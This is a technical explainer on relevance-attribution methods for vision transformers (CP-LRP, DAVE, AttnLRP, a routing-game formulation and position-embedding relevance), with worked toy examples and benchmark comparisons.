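CP-LRP holds part of the computation constant in two kinds of layer and uses the ordinary derivative everywhere else, including at a ViT's GELU neurons, where that derivative does not conserve relevance. GELU multiplies its input by a gate, $\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. DAVE holds this gate constant too, so the slope is the output divided by the input and relevance passes through unchanged.

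What remains of each layer is its effective transformation, which Wróbel and colleagues write in one of two forms. It either mixes tokens with one matrix and features with another, or multiplies each entry by a gate.

| Layer | Action across tokens | Action on features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | None | Learned weight matrix |
| Attention head | Attention weights | Value and output projections |
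| Layer normalisation | Each token divided by its own standard deviation | Fixed matrix that subtracts the mean |
| GELU | None | Each entry multiplied by its gate |

A skip connection adds the identity matrix to its branch's matrix. Multiplying all these matrices together gives a single matrix for the network, with one row per class. For a 224 × 224 colour image, each row has 150,528 coefficients, one for each colour value. Multiplying a class's row by the image gives the class score minus the contributions of the biases, position embeddings and initial class token.

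DAVE computes the row of coefficients in a single backward pass, without building the matrices. It gives each layer two copies of its input, one that the layer transforms and a detached one that the layer uses to compute the attention weights, standard deviations and gates. The idea is similar to that behind B-cos networks, which are image classifiers designed so that their input-dependent matrix can serve as the explanation. DAVE also runs on B-cos networks.

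One pass of this kind gives a noisy, grid-like map, so DAVE repeats it 50 times on slightly altered copies of the image:

```
total = 0
repeat 50 times:
    draw a small spatial change t and Gaussian noise e
    x_new = t(x + e)
    score = forward(x_new), with weights, deviations and gates detached
    total = total + undo_t(gradient(score, x_new))
map = (total / 50) * x
```

The spatial changes are rotations of up to 20° either way, shifts of up to a tenth of the image along each axis, and horizontal flips half the time. Wróbel and colleagues chose the rotation range after finding that predicted probabilities for 6,000 ImageNet pictures changed relatively little within it. Their metrics did not improve beyond 50 samples.

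The final multiplication uses the original image, so a colour value that equals zero after preprocessing, usually a mid-grey, gets no relevance however large its coefficient.

### Why averaging removes the patch grid

A ViT applies the same linear projection to every patch, and this projection weights some positions more heavily than others. A pixel's coefficient therefore depends partly on its position within the patch. This pattern repeats every 16 pixels and appears in the map as a grid.

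The patch grid is fixed to the frame of the picture, so shifting the picture three pixels to the right moves the horse but not the patch boundaries. Shifting the resulting relevance map three pixels back returns the horse to its original position and leaves the grid three pixels to the left of where it was. When many maps made with different shifts are combined, the horse's relevance adds up in one place and the grid blurs.

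For example, suppose a one-dimensional image has patches four pixels wide, the first pixel of every patch gets a spurious value of 4, and a real feature elsewhere gets 5. The two are hard to tell apart in a single map. After averaging over shifts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 pixels, the spurious pattern becomes 1 at every pixel, and the feature stands out at 6. DAVE's shifts reach about 22 pixels in each direction, more than a whole patch, so they cover every alignment with the patch grid. Rotations also break up patterns that run along the image axes.

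This step is modelled on the Reynolds operator, which averages over a complete group of transformations and keeps only the part that all of them preserve. DAVE's small rotations and shifts don't form a group, because two rotations of 20° make one of 40°, which is outside the range. Wróbel and colleagues therefore prove the weaker result that the averaging keeps everything that moves with the picture and never enlarges the rest, though it may not remove the rest completely.

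Averaging has a price in terms of the original argument. Each pass uses the weights of an altered copy, so the finished map no longer describes one forward pass. With spatial changes alone, and ignoring interpolation, the map adds up to the average bias-free score of the 50 copies. Adding noise breaks even that, because coefficients from noisy pictures multiply a clean one. And the noise is not small. For conventional ViTs, DAVE mixes the picture with noise according to

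$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + \sqrt{1-(1-t)^2}\;\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 0.5$$

If the pixel values have a variance of 1, noise makes up 44% of the variance at $t = 0.25$ and 75% at $t = 0.5$. Wróbel and colleagues found this mixture more robust than mild noise at a single level. They also found that ViT-B/16's predictions are more sensitive to noise than those of DeiT-III, a ViT of the same size trained with a different recipe. Some of the coefficients in a ViT-B/16 map may therefore come from copies that the model no longer classifies with any confidence.

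Whether the grid is an error is also debatable. If the model weights a pixel more heavily because of its place in the patch, the output depends more on that pixel, and a faithful map of this image should show that. Wróbel and colleagues concede that such components contribute to the model's behaviour, but remove them because they tell the viewer little about an individual prediction.

*Playing the Network Backward* tests its method with and without a similar averaging step (rotations of up to 10°, shifts of up to 5%, flips, no noise). On ViT-B/16, averaging raised the pixel-flipping area over the first 20% of removals from 6.97 to 7.72, where lower is better. When the test removed squares of 39 × 39 pixels instead, the scores were 4.85 and 4.86. Averaging thus worsened the ranking of individual pixels but barely changed the ranking of larger regions, as one would expect if part of the grid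 was real. The same paper also tuned DAVE over 54 configurations on 50 validation images. The same configuration was best for both localisation and faithfulness, and it used noise and flips but no rotations or shifts.

The averaging makes the maps more consistent. In an example from Wróbel and colleagues, DAVE's highlights stayed on the same features after the picture was slightly rotated and shifted, while those of AttnLRP and LeGrad moved. But DAVE enforces this consistency by construction, so this is weak evidence that the highlighted features are the right ones.

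### Backward propagation as a routing game

*Playing the Network Backward* reaches fixed attention weights from a different starting point, a 2025 result by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos, who proved that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a two-player game on the network's graph. The paper adapts this to attribution with a routing game. Play begins at the class score and moves backward from neuron to neuron until it reaches a pixel. A pixel's relevance depends on how much weighted traffic reaches it.

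At each neuron, play stops if the neuron is inactive. Otherwise, play moves with equal probability to the neuron's positive or negative contributions, and the turn passes to the opponent if it moves to the negative ones. The player whose turn it is then picks an input. Traffic is weighted by $2\alpha$ on the positive branch and by $2\beta$ on the negative branch. A pixel's relevance is the first player's traffic minus the opponent's, multiplied by the score.

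The neuron with contributions 3 and −1 and an output of 2 shows how this works with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. Half of the play takes the positive branch, where it counts four times, so the first input has traffic of 2 and relevance of 4. The other half counts twice and belongs to the opponent, so the second input has relevance of −2. The alpha-beta rule gave the same relevances in the earlier table, and the paper proves that the game and the rule agree in general for ReLU networks.

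The rule for picking an input comes from a trade-off. A player wants a large payoff, which is the logarithm of the contribution, but also receives a bonus for keeping the choice random. The temperature $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. In the solution, the player picks input $i$ with probability proportional to

$$(a_i\,w_{ij})^{1/\tau}$$

where $a_i w_{ij}$ is the size of its contribution on the branch in question. With contributions of 3 and 1 on the same branch, a temperature of 1 gives the inputs 75% and 25% of the traffic, which is ordinary proportional sharing. At 0.4 the split is 94% to 6%, and at 2 it is 63% to 37%. A low temperature therefore concentrates the map on the strongest routes, and a high one spreads it into the surroundings.

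The temperature $\tau$ is unrelated to the sharpness of the model's own softmax. It acts only locally, by setting how each player splits traffic, and the contributions being split are still those of the forward pass. Solving the whole game at another temperature would imply different activations, so the map would describe a different network. The equivalence with the alpha-beta rule holds only at $\tau = 1$.

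### Attention weights as a reference policy

The game needs an extra ingredient for attention, because a player who picks among tokens should respect the weights that the model gave them. *Playing the Network Backward* supplies the detached softmax row as a reference policy. The player gains from choosing tokens with large value contributions and pays a penalty for departing from the reference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The best choice is to pick token $k$ with probability

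$$\pi(k) = \frac{A_{ik}\,u_k}{\sum_m A_{im}\,u_m}$$

where $u_k$ is the size of the token's value contribution on the current branch. If two tokens have weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and contributions of 4 and 1, the products are 1.2 and 0.7, so the first token gets 63% of the traffic despite its smaller weight.

The attention theorem follows from this. When play goes through an attention block with the realised softmax row as its reference, the relevance arriving at the block's input is exactly what the alpha-beta rule would assign if the block were a linear layer with those attention weights fixed. No relevance passes through the queries or keys.

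The theorem treats the attention weights and the value projection as one combined layer. This matters because the alpha-beta rule amplifies contributions each time it is applied. Suppose a single token's features contribute 3 and −1 to one value entry, and the entry's relevance after the attention step is 1. The combined rule gives the features relevances of 2 and −1. Applying the rule to each step separately doubles the relevance at the value entry, because there are no negative contributions to subtract, and then gives the features 4 and −2. Attention weights are never negative, so combining the two steps doesn't change the sign of any contribution.

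Each softmax row is the solution of a game in which a player collects the query-key scores $e_{ij}$ plus an entropy bonus at temperature 1. The paper calls this player an oracle. The oracle acts in the forward pass, and the backward player uses its policy as the reference.

None of this proves that relevance should avoid the queries and keys. The oracle receives no traffic because the game was set up that way, and one could design another game in which it does. The paper acknowledges this, describing the choice to hold the weights, normalisation statistics and gates fixed as "a modeling assumption about the explanation question". The theorem shows what follows from that assumption and gives the alpha-beta rule a precise meaning inside an attention block.

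Two conventions in the game also weaken the link between a patch's relevance and its share of the score. First, the game splits traffic equally between the two summands at a skip connection. If the skip path carries 10 and the branch adds 1, each gets 50%, whereas proportional sharing would give them 91% and 9%. (The code passes the full amount to both. This multiplies every map by $2^{24}$ in a ViT-B/16, which has 24 skip connections, but normalising the map removes the factor.) Second, the code detaches both the mean and the standard deviation in layer normalisation. DAVE, which the paper cites as its model for this step, subtracts the mean with a fixed matrix and keeps that subtraction in the backward pass. For the token (1, 2, 6), Gradient×Input through a layer with both statistics detached assigned a relevance of 2.78 to a score of 1.39, so the paper's statement that this treatment preserves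 conservation cannot hold for the features alone.

### Weights that the model did not use

So far the reference policy has been the realised one, the attention weights the model computed. The game makes it easy to substitute another policy, and *Playing the Network Backward* does so with a setting called $\lambda_{\mathrm{sm}}$, in order to send relevance through tokens that are stable under noise in the image.

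To estimate stability, the method assumes a certain amount of noise in every pixel and carries its variance forward through the network along with the activations. This yields an uncertainty $s_k$ for each token $k$. The backward pass then adds $\lambda_{\mathrm{sm}}\,s_k$ to the query-key scores and applies the softmax again, which gives

$$\tilde A_{ik} \propto A_{ik}\,\exp(\lambda_{\mathrm{sm}}\,s_k), \qquad \lambda_{\mathrm{sm}} \le 0$$

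The prediction doesn't change, because the forward pass still uses the original weights. The estimate is rough. It comes from the variance of the token's query projection, even though the token acts as a key here, and every token that attends to it gets the same estimate. The paper calls the estimate a proxy, distinct from the actual standard deviation of the query-key score.

The example head with query 1, whose weights are 0.881 and 0.119, shows how far this can depart from the model. If the first token's value stays at 2, the second token's value rises from 0 to 1, and their uncertainties are 0.3 and 0.1, then with $\lambda_{\mathrm{sm}} = -10$ the shifted weights are almost exactly 0.5 each.

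| | Realised weights | Shifted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first token | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the second token | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Output these weights would give | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| First token's share of relevance | 94% | 67% |
| Second token's share of relevance | 6% | 33% |

The shares add up to 100% in both columns because the routing probabilities are normalised for any reference. A conservation check would therefore pass even when relevance has followed the wrong weights. Comparing the outputs in the third row would reveal the error.

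In experiments on ViT-B/16, the shift moved more relevance onto the annotated object. It affected faithfulness only slightly until it became extreme. The scores below come from 565 test images, with the other settings at the values the paper selected for faithfulness. Lower is better in both rows.

| $\lambda_{\mathrm{sm}}$ | 0 | −1 | −2 | −5 | −10 | −50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, first 20% | 6.87 | 6.83 | 6.81 | 6.78 | 6.97 | 8.13 |
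| Removal of 39 × 39 squares | 4.80 | 4.79 | 4.79 | 4.81 | 4.88 | 5.93 |

The best pixel-flipping score is only 0.09 better than the score with realised weights, and the second test shows no clear gain. With a shift of −50, the map ranks pixels about as badly as the raw gradient, which scored 8.08. With the settings selected for localisation, a shift of −10 slightly worsened the pixel-flipping score, from 7.38 to 7.48.

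A shifted map combines altered attention weights with activations and a score from the unaltered run, so it isn't obvious what the map explains. It doesn't describe the model as it ran, because that model didn't use the altered weights. It also doesn't describe a model that gives less weight to unstable tokens, because in such a model every later token, standard deviation and attention weight would differ, and so would the score.

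DAVE also departs from the realised weights, but less radically, because its coefficients come from weights the model computed on similar images. A temperature below 1 departs from them in the same way as $\lambda_{\mathrm{sm}}$, since it attributes more to strong inputs than they contributed. The paper's selected configurations for ViT-B/16, one for localisation and one for faithfulness, both combine a low temperature with shifted attention, so the exact theorems cover neither.

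A more defensible reading is that a shifted map shows which routes to the score pass through stable tokens. That may be useful to know, and the shift can produce a cleaner outline of the object. But the map could also mislead someone checking a classifier for faults. If the model recognises horses by a faint texture that a little noise would destroy, the tokens carrying that texture will tend to have high uncertainty, and the shift will move relevance from them to more stable tokens.

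## Sending relevance through the softmax and the query-key product

When a method treats the attention weights as fixed, queries and keys receive no relevance. But the weights also depend on the image, so the method leaves out part of how the image produced the score.

CP-LRP can miss the image's entire effect on the output. Suppose a head has two tokens whose values are always 1 and 0, and the image changes only their keys. The output then depends on the image only through the attention weights, yet CP-LRP assigns all the relevance to the constant value of 1. A milder version of this problem occurs in the first block of every ViT. The class token starts as a learned constant, so its value in that block is the same for every image, and the patches' keys determine how much weight the class token gives to that value. CP-LRP gives the patches no relevance for this effect.

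AttnLRP propagates relevance through the softmax and the query-key product, both of which CP-LRP skips. Achtibat and colleagues argue that stopping at the attention weights makes the maps less faithful. Stopping there also makes it impossible to attribute a prediction to single neurons in the query and key layers, which matters for studying how a head selects its patches.

### Two rules from one Taylor expansion

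Both of AttnLRP's attention rules start from a straight-line approximation. For a layer with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $f_j$, a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual input gives

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\,x_i + b_j$$

where $J_{ji}$ is the slope of output $j$ with respect to input $i$, and $b_j$ is whatever the other terms leave over. Each term $J_{ji}x_i$ counts as the contribution of input $i$ and gets the fraction $J_{ji}x_i/f_j$ of that output's relevance, as in the propagation form of Gradient×Input. That leaves open who gets the relevance of the remainder $b_j$.

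For the softmax, take one row of attention weights $A_j$ and the query-key scores $e_j$ behind them. The slope of $A_j$ with respect to $e_i$ is $A_j(\mathbf{1}_{i=j} - A_i)$. The factor $A_j$ cancels against the denominator, which leaves

$$R(e_i) = e_i\Big(R(A_i) - A_i\sum_j R(A_j)\Big)$$

Here the remainder keeps its relevance, as a bias would, and nothing further back receives it.

For a product $ab$, each factor's contribution is the whole product, so the contributions sum to $2ab$, as with Gradient×Input, and the remainder is $-ab$. Achtibat and colleagues divide that remainder equally, so each factor gets half the relevance. Shapley values with a zero baseline give the same split, because the product stays at zero until both factors are present, and each factor comes last in half of the possible orders.

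In an attention head, the output first divides its relevance among the tokens in proportion to $A_{ij}v_j$. Each of these summands then splits its share in half between the weight and the value. With $p$ running over the features of the value vector, the attention weight receives

$$R(A_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip}}\,R(o_{ip})$$

The values receive the same terms, summed over $i$ instead of $p$. The query-key product works in the same way, and both products conserve relevance.

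Achtibat and colleagues treat the two remainders differently because a product of zeros is zero, while a softmax over $N$ zeros returns $1/N$, which they regard as a kind of built-in bias. They also avoid forcing the softmax to conserve relevance because this can cause the same division by zero as an identity rule for a whole layer normalisation. They tried two conserving rules on a question to the language model LLaMA 2. One spread the remainder equally over the scores, and the other passed each weight's relevance straight to its score. With both, relevance ranged from about $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$, whereas with AttnLRP and CP-LRP it stayed between −4 and 4.

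### One head, step by step

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes how relevance passes from the output to the weights and values, then through the softmax, and then to the queries and keys. The table applies these steps to the two-token head with query 1, where the first token's key and value are both 2 and the second token's are both 0.

| Step | Receiver | Relevance |
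|---|---|---|
| Start | Output of the head | 1.762 |
| Weights times values | First token's value | 0.881 |
| | First token's attention weight | 0.881 |
| Softmax | First token's query-key score | 0.210 |
| Query times key | First token's key | 0.105 |
| | Query | 0.105 |

The first token gets 0.986 and the query 0.105, a total of 1.091, or 62% of the output. The softmax absorbs the other 0.671. In a full ViT block, the shares of values, keys and queries then pass back through their linear projections and add up at the normalised tokens. When the class token supplies the query, the query's share goes to the class token and reaches the patches only through earlier blocks, where they contributed to that query.

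Gradient×Input gave the same head 1.76 through the value, 0.42 through the key and 0.42 through the query. AttnLRP gives half of the first number and a quarter of each of the others. The same fractions hold for any head, so the covariance from the analysis of Gradient×Input returns with a smaller factor:

$$\sum R(\text{values, keys, queries}) = \frac12\sum_i R(o_i) + \frac12\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(e, v)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}$$

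If the covariance is zero, the head loses half its relevance. It conserves relevance only if the covariance term happens to be as large as the relevance of the output.

The extra rules help when one token draws attention away from another. Suppose the query is still 1, but the first token has a value of 2 and a key of 0, and the second has a value of 0 and a key of 2. The second token now receives 88% of the attention, which reduces the output to 0.24.

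| | Gradient×Input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token (has the content) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Second token (takes the attention) | −0.42 | 0 | −0.105 |
| Query | −0.42 | 0 | −0.105 |
| Sum | −0.60 | 0.24 | −0.09 |

CP-LRP misses the distractor, while AttnLRP gives it a relevance of −0.105, which has the right sign. This is a low estimate of the damage, since setting the distractor's key to zero would raise the output from 0.24 to 1. However, the AttnLRP relevances have a negative sum, even though the head raises the score. The distractor's relevance also changes when a constant is added to all the query-key scores, which leaves the softmax unchanged. The earlier head with query −1 has the same values and attention weights, but its scores are −2 and 0 instead of 0 and 2, and AttnLRP gives its second token no relevance.

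### How much relevance gets through the softmax

The comparison with a bias explains only part of the relevance that the softmax absorbs. In the two-token head with query 1, zero scores would give the first token a weight of 0.5. The scores therefore raise the weight by 0.381, from 0.5 to 0.881, but the rule passes on only 0.210.

A ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, so the constant part is 1/197, or about 0.005, and almost all of any large attention weight comes from the scores. Suppose one token has a score of $e$, the other 196 have a score of 0, and only the first token's value matters for the class. For each unit of relevance that arrives at the first token's attention weight $A$, the rule passes on $e(1 - A)$.

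| Query-key score | Attention weight | Relevance passed on per unit received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 3.13 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 0.999 | 0.01 |

At a score of 4, three times as much relevance comes out as went in, so the "bias" is negative and larger in magnitude than the quantity it belongs to. At a score of 12, the head selects a single patch, but the query and key that produced that choice get almost no relevance because the softmax is nearly flat there. Achtibat and colleagues describe this flattening and note that the value path still carries its half of the relevance, which keeps the patch visible in the attribution map. But relevance was sent through the softmax to explain where the head attends, and this rule assigns the least relevance to the query and key when the head is most selective.

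In trained models, the drawbacks of propagating relevance through the softmax seem to outweigh the benefits. In an ablation, Nishankar and colleagues found that the softmax rule retained 29% of the relevance, compared with 82% for CP-LRP. They conclude that the softmax rule sharpens the relevance map, but that the map no longer decomposes the class score.

### One backward pass with halved slopes

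An LRP rule multiplies by a layer's inputs and divides by its outputs. The inputs of one layer are the outputs of the layer before it, so when the rules run in sequence, these factors cancel, leaving a chain of slopes and one multiplication by the input at the end. LXT's documentation shows this for an MLP, where only the activation function's slope differs from ordinary backpropagation.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* extended the idea to AttnLRP. The equal split at a product needs half the usual slope, which a program can get by detaching half of the result:

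```
def half(u):
    return 0.5 * u + detach(0.5 * u)

e = half(Q @ K.T) / sqrt(d_h)
A = softmax(e)            # ordinary derivative
o = half(A @ V)
```

The function returns its input unchanged, so the prediction stays the same, but it halves the gradient in the backward pass. The softmax code needs no change because its relevance rule is already Gradient×Input. If the denominators in layer normalisation are also detached, one ordinary backward pass is enough, and multiplying any activation by its gradient gives the relevance at that point in the network.

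This version ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original LXT code on BERT, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a small Llama model. LXT's package page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, now recommends it for most users. The original version, which explicitly computes the relevance of every layer, is still available for people who want to study the rules.

Halving is appropriate only where both factors depend on the image. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) applies LRP to DINOv3, a vision transformer with an extra operation called LayerScale. LayerScale multiplies features by learned constants, so the paper leaves its slope unchanged.

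### Noise in vision transformers

Achtibat and colleagues blame the noise in ViT maps on gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradients change erratically between nearly identical inputs. They speculate that language models are more robust because text is discrete.

Their remedy is a gamma rule that works on contributions instead of weights. If $c_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$, and the neuron's output $z_j$ is positive, then

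$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ij} + \gamma\,c_{ij}^+}{z_j + \gamma\sum_k c_{kj}^+}\,R_j$$

For a neuron with a negative output, the rule boosts the negative contributions instead. In both cases, it gives more weight to inputs whose contributions have the same sign as the output, even when features are negative.

Choosing the strength $\gamma$ requires a search. Achtibat and colleagues tried the epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules, and a rule that keeps only positive contributions, on each type of layer. The most faithful combination used $\gamma = 0.25$ for the patch embedding, $\gamma = 0.05$ for the linear layers outside attention, and the epsilon rule for the linear layers inside it. The same settings were also best for CP-LRP and for two larger ViTs, but Achtibat and colleagues warn that other models may need different ones.

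### AttnLRP's own tests on ImageNet

The main experiment applied pixel flipping to 3,200 random ImageNet pictures and a ViT-B/16, with removed pixels set to zero. Each attribution method's score is the area between two curves of the class score, one for removing the most relevant pixels first and one for removing the least relevant first. Higher is better. With AttnLRP, the class score averaged 1.48 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 7.67 when the least relevant were, so the method scored 6.19. An appendix includes the same test on two larger models, one with 32-pixel patches.

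| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| GAE | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

The two LRP methods with the gamma rule beat KernelSHAP with a small fraction of the computation. KernelSHAP has to run the model on 2,000 altered copies of the picture to estimate Shapley values for about 100 regions.

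AttnLRP comes first in every column, but its treatment of the softmax contributes little to that result. Switching CP-LRP from the epsilon rule to the gamma rule added 3.53 points on ViT-B/16, and sending relevance through the softmax and the query-key product added another 0.13. On the larger models, the change of rule in the linear layers added 10 and 27 times as many points as the change in attention. The standard errors are 0.02 for ViT-B/16 and 0.04 for the others, so the lead of 0.07 on ViT-L/32 could be due to chance. The table has no row for AttnLRP with the epsilon rule, so it doesn't show whether the softmax rule helps or hurts without the gamma rule to reduce the noise.

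The attention rules made more difference in language models. For LLaMA 2 on Wikipedia text, Achtibat and colleagues replaced only CP-LRP's attention rules with AttnLRP's, and the score on a similar test rose from 7.85 to 9.49. Replacing the rules for the gated MLPs as well raised it to 10.93. Flan-T5, whose layers are more like those of a standard ViT, gained much less. The share of cases in which the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer rose from 90% to 94%.

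The advantage also does not hold for all language models. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* measured how often the subject of a verb was among the two most relevant tokens when a model chose the verb's form. AttnLRP placed it there in 88% of sentences for a small Llama 3 model, compared with 69% for CP-LRP. For the smallest GPT-2, CP-LRP did better, with 74% compared with 71% for AttnLRP, and the paper gives no explanation for the reversal.

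### What people use for ViTs

For standard vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues recommend bypassing the softmax when efficiency is a priority. They describe the difference in faithfulness as minimal and note that the softmax adds to the shattering. They also offer a softmax rule that keeps only positive contributions, which they say can improve faithfulness further but takes more computation.

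Most later work has also used CP-LRP. Nishankar and colleagues made it their default for every architecture, even though the softmax rule localised objects better on ViT-B. They suspect that the softmax rule did better there because it counts the class token's attention twice. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* uses CP-LRP inside attention, the configuration LXT provides for vision transformers, and reports that it conserved relevance substantially better than the full set of AttnLRP rules. The paper still calls its method AttnLRP, so a heatmap with that label may contain no relevance sent through the softmax. Readers comparing published maps therefore need to check which attention rule each one used.

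The choice of $\gamma$ is less settled. LXT's *Quickstart* tells users to try three values for the patch embedding and five for the linear layers, then compare the 15 heatmaps by eye. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* gives the same advice for an OpenCLIP model. This is risky because people tend to prefer the map that outlines the object, whether or not the classifier relies on it. A deletion test on a few dozen images would take more work but would check the heatmaps against the model's behaviour.

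### Relevance on the position embeddings

Queries and keys are not the only part of a transformer that most maps leave out. A ViT adds a position embedding $P_i$ to the content $E_i$ of each patch before the first block. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, a NeurIPS paper, point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers never give the position its own share. They propose to treat each input as a pair of content and position, and to divide the relevance that reaches the sum with the epsilon rule, feature by feature:

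$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(E_i + P_i)}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}$$

If the content contributes 3 to a feature and the position contributes 1, and the feature has a relevance of 2, the content receives 1.5 and the position 0.5. Bakish and colleagues use AttnLRP for the rest of the network. In three sizes of DeiT, a family of ViTs, positions received between 9% and 22% of the total relevance.

The final map then adds the content and position shares for each patch, but only the positive entries. This undermines much of the argument for the method, which depends on relevance being conserved. If the content contributes 3 and the position −1 to a feature with a relevance of 2, the rule correctly returns 3 and −1, but the last step drops the −1 and gives the patch 3 instead of 2.

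Bakish and colleagues ran two tests that masked pixels and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve. In both, the maps explained the predicted class. The researchers also turned each map into an outline and measured its overlap with the annotated object and background. The arrows go from AttnLRP to their method.

| Model | Relevance on positions | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Overlap with annotation (higher is better) |
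|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT Tiny | 16.8% | 43.8 → 50.1 | 2.8 → 3.6 | 52.9 → 55.9 |
| DeiT Small | 22.4% | 50.7 → 53.5 | 10.5 → 9.1 | 50.0 → 51.7 |
| DeiT Base | 9.2% | 52.2 → 55.0 | 10.8 → 9.9 | 50.1 → 51.4 |

The new maps are better at finding pixels the model can do without, but less reliable at finding the ones it needs most. When the maps explained the annotated class instead of the predicted one, masking the most relevant pixels first gave a worse score on both Tiny and Base. This fits the example pictures, where relevance on positions spreads over the whole animal while AttnLRP concentrates on a few patches, such as a beak. The tables compare only complete methods, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from positions and how much from dropping negative entries.

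Instead of a position embedding at the input, some newer transformers use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues give half the relevance of the rotated query or key to the rotation. CP-LRP could not do this because it sends no relevance to queries and keys. But the rotation gets its half whether or not the position mattered, even when the angle is zero. On a LLaMA 2 model, a ranking by position relevance alone scored 0.771, close to AttnLRP's 0.779, and the combination scored 0.796. Much of the relevance this rule assigns to position may simply be the relevance of the query-key path, so these scores may not be strong evidence that positions matter.

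The relevance of a position embedding is clearer in a ViT with position embeddings at the input. The embedding of the top left patch is the same in every picture, but its relevance varies because the slopes depend on the image. Positive relevance means that the model's information about the patch's position raised the score. Bakish and colleagues expect this to matter for objects that usually appear in a particular place, such as boats on water or airplanes in the sky, but they did not test it.

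A relevance map that adds position to content shows more than which pixels count as evidence, because even a blank patch of sky can light up due to its location. If the bottom left corner of a horse picture lights up, the cause could be the copyright tag or the corner itself, and someone checking the classifier needs to know which. Separate maps for position and content would distinguish the two.

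Masking pixels doesn't directly test the position map either, because a masked patch keeps its position embedding. A better test would be to swap the position embeddings of two patches while leaving their pixels in place.

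## Does fixing the attention weights leave out evidence?

A patch can lower a class score just by drawing attention away from other patches, as the distractor token did in the earlier example. CP-LRP leaves this effect out, while AttnLRP includes it but gives up conservation to do so.

People disagree partly because they want different things from an attribution map. They may want it to cover every route from the image to the score, to have values that add up to the score, or to match the effect of removing a patch. A method can have one of these properties without the others, even in a very small attention head.

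### A patch that only takes attention

Suppose a head attends to two patches with values 1 and 0 and query-key scores 0 and ln 3. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.25 and 0.75, so the output, which we take as the class score, is 0.25. If patch 2 is removed, patch 1 gets all the attention and the output rises to 1. Patch 2 therefore lowers the output by 0.75, yet CP-LRP gives it zero relevance because its value is zero.

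AttnLRP's result follows from the published rules. To keep the calculation short, we can stop at the query-key scores and count each one's relevance towards its patch. The output's relevance of 0.25 belongs entirely to the product of patch 1's weight and value, so each of those two factors gets 0.125. The softmax rule then gives

$$R(e_1) = 0\cdot(0.125 - 0.25\cdot 0.125) = 0, \qquad R(e_2) = \ln 3\cdot(0 - 0.75\cdot 0.125) = -0.103$$

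Patch 2 now has the right sign, but the two patches together receive only 0.022, or 9% of the output. The table also lists leave-one-out scores, computed by deleting the patch from the softmax, and Shapley values that assume a head without patches outputs zero.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| AttnLRP | 0.125 | −0.103 | 0.022 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
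| Shapley values | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0.25 |

The Shapley values average each patch's effect over the two possible orders of adding the patches. Adding patch 1 first raises the output from 0 to 1, and patch 2 then lowers it to 0.25. Adding patch 2 first leaves the output at 0, and patch 1 then raises it to 0.25. The averages include the competition for attention and still add up to the score. So a method can cover the query-key path and still conserve relevance, and AttnLRP's missing relevance is due to its particular softmax rule.

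The size of patch 2's effect depends on what "removing" it means. Setting its value to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. Setting its query-key score to zero makes the weights equal and raises the output to 0.5, and only deleting it from the softmax raises the output to 1. CP-LRP's answer is correct if removal sets the patch's value to zero but leaves its attention weight unchanged. A patch painted grey in a removal test still has a token and a key, so it can still receive attention, and its effect on the model's score could be quite different from that of a deleted token.

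Leave-one-out can also miss evidence that CP-LRP detects. In the self-repair example from Edin and colleagues, leave-one-out assigns zero to both matching tokens, while CP-LRP assigns 0.5 to each. A method's scores can therefore differ from the results of single removals without being wrong.

### Query-key scores have no natural zero

Like the distractor's relevance, AttnLRP's −0.103 depends on a constant that has no effect on the softmax. Subtracting ln 3 from both query-key scores changes them to −ln 3 and 0 but leaves the weights and the output the same. Because patch 2's score is now zero, the rule gives it no relevance. The −0.103 moves to patch 1, whose total falls from 0.125 to 0.022.

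Other shifts can make the relevances arbitrarily large. Adding 10 to both original scores gives patch 1's score a relevance of 0.94 and patch 2's a relevance of −1.04. These still sum to −0.103, so checking the total would not reveal the change.

This happens because the rule multiplies each slope by the score itself, as if a score of zero meant that the token was absent. But a token with a score of zero still receives a positive attention weight. Its score would have to be minus infinity to remove it from the softmax.

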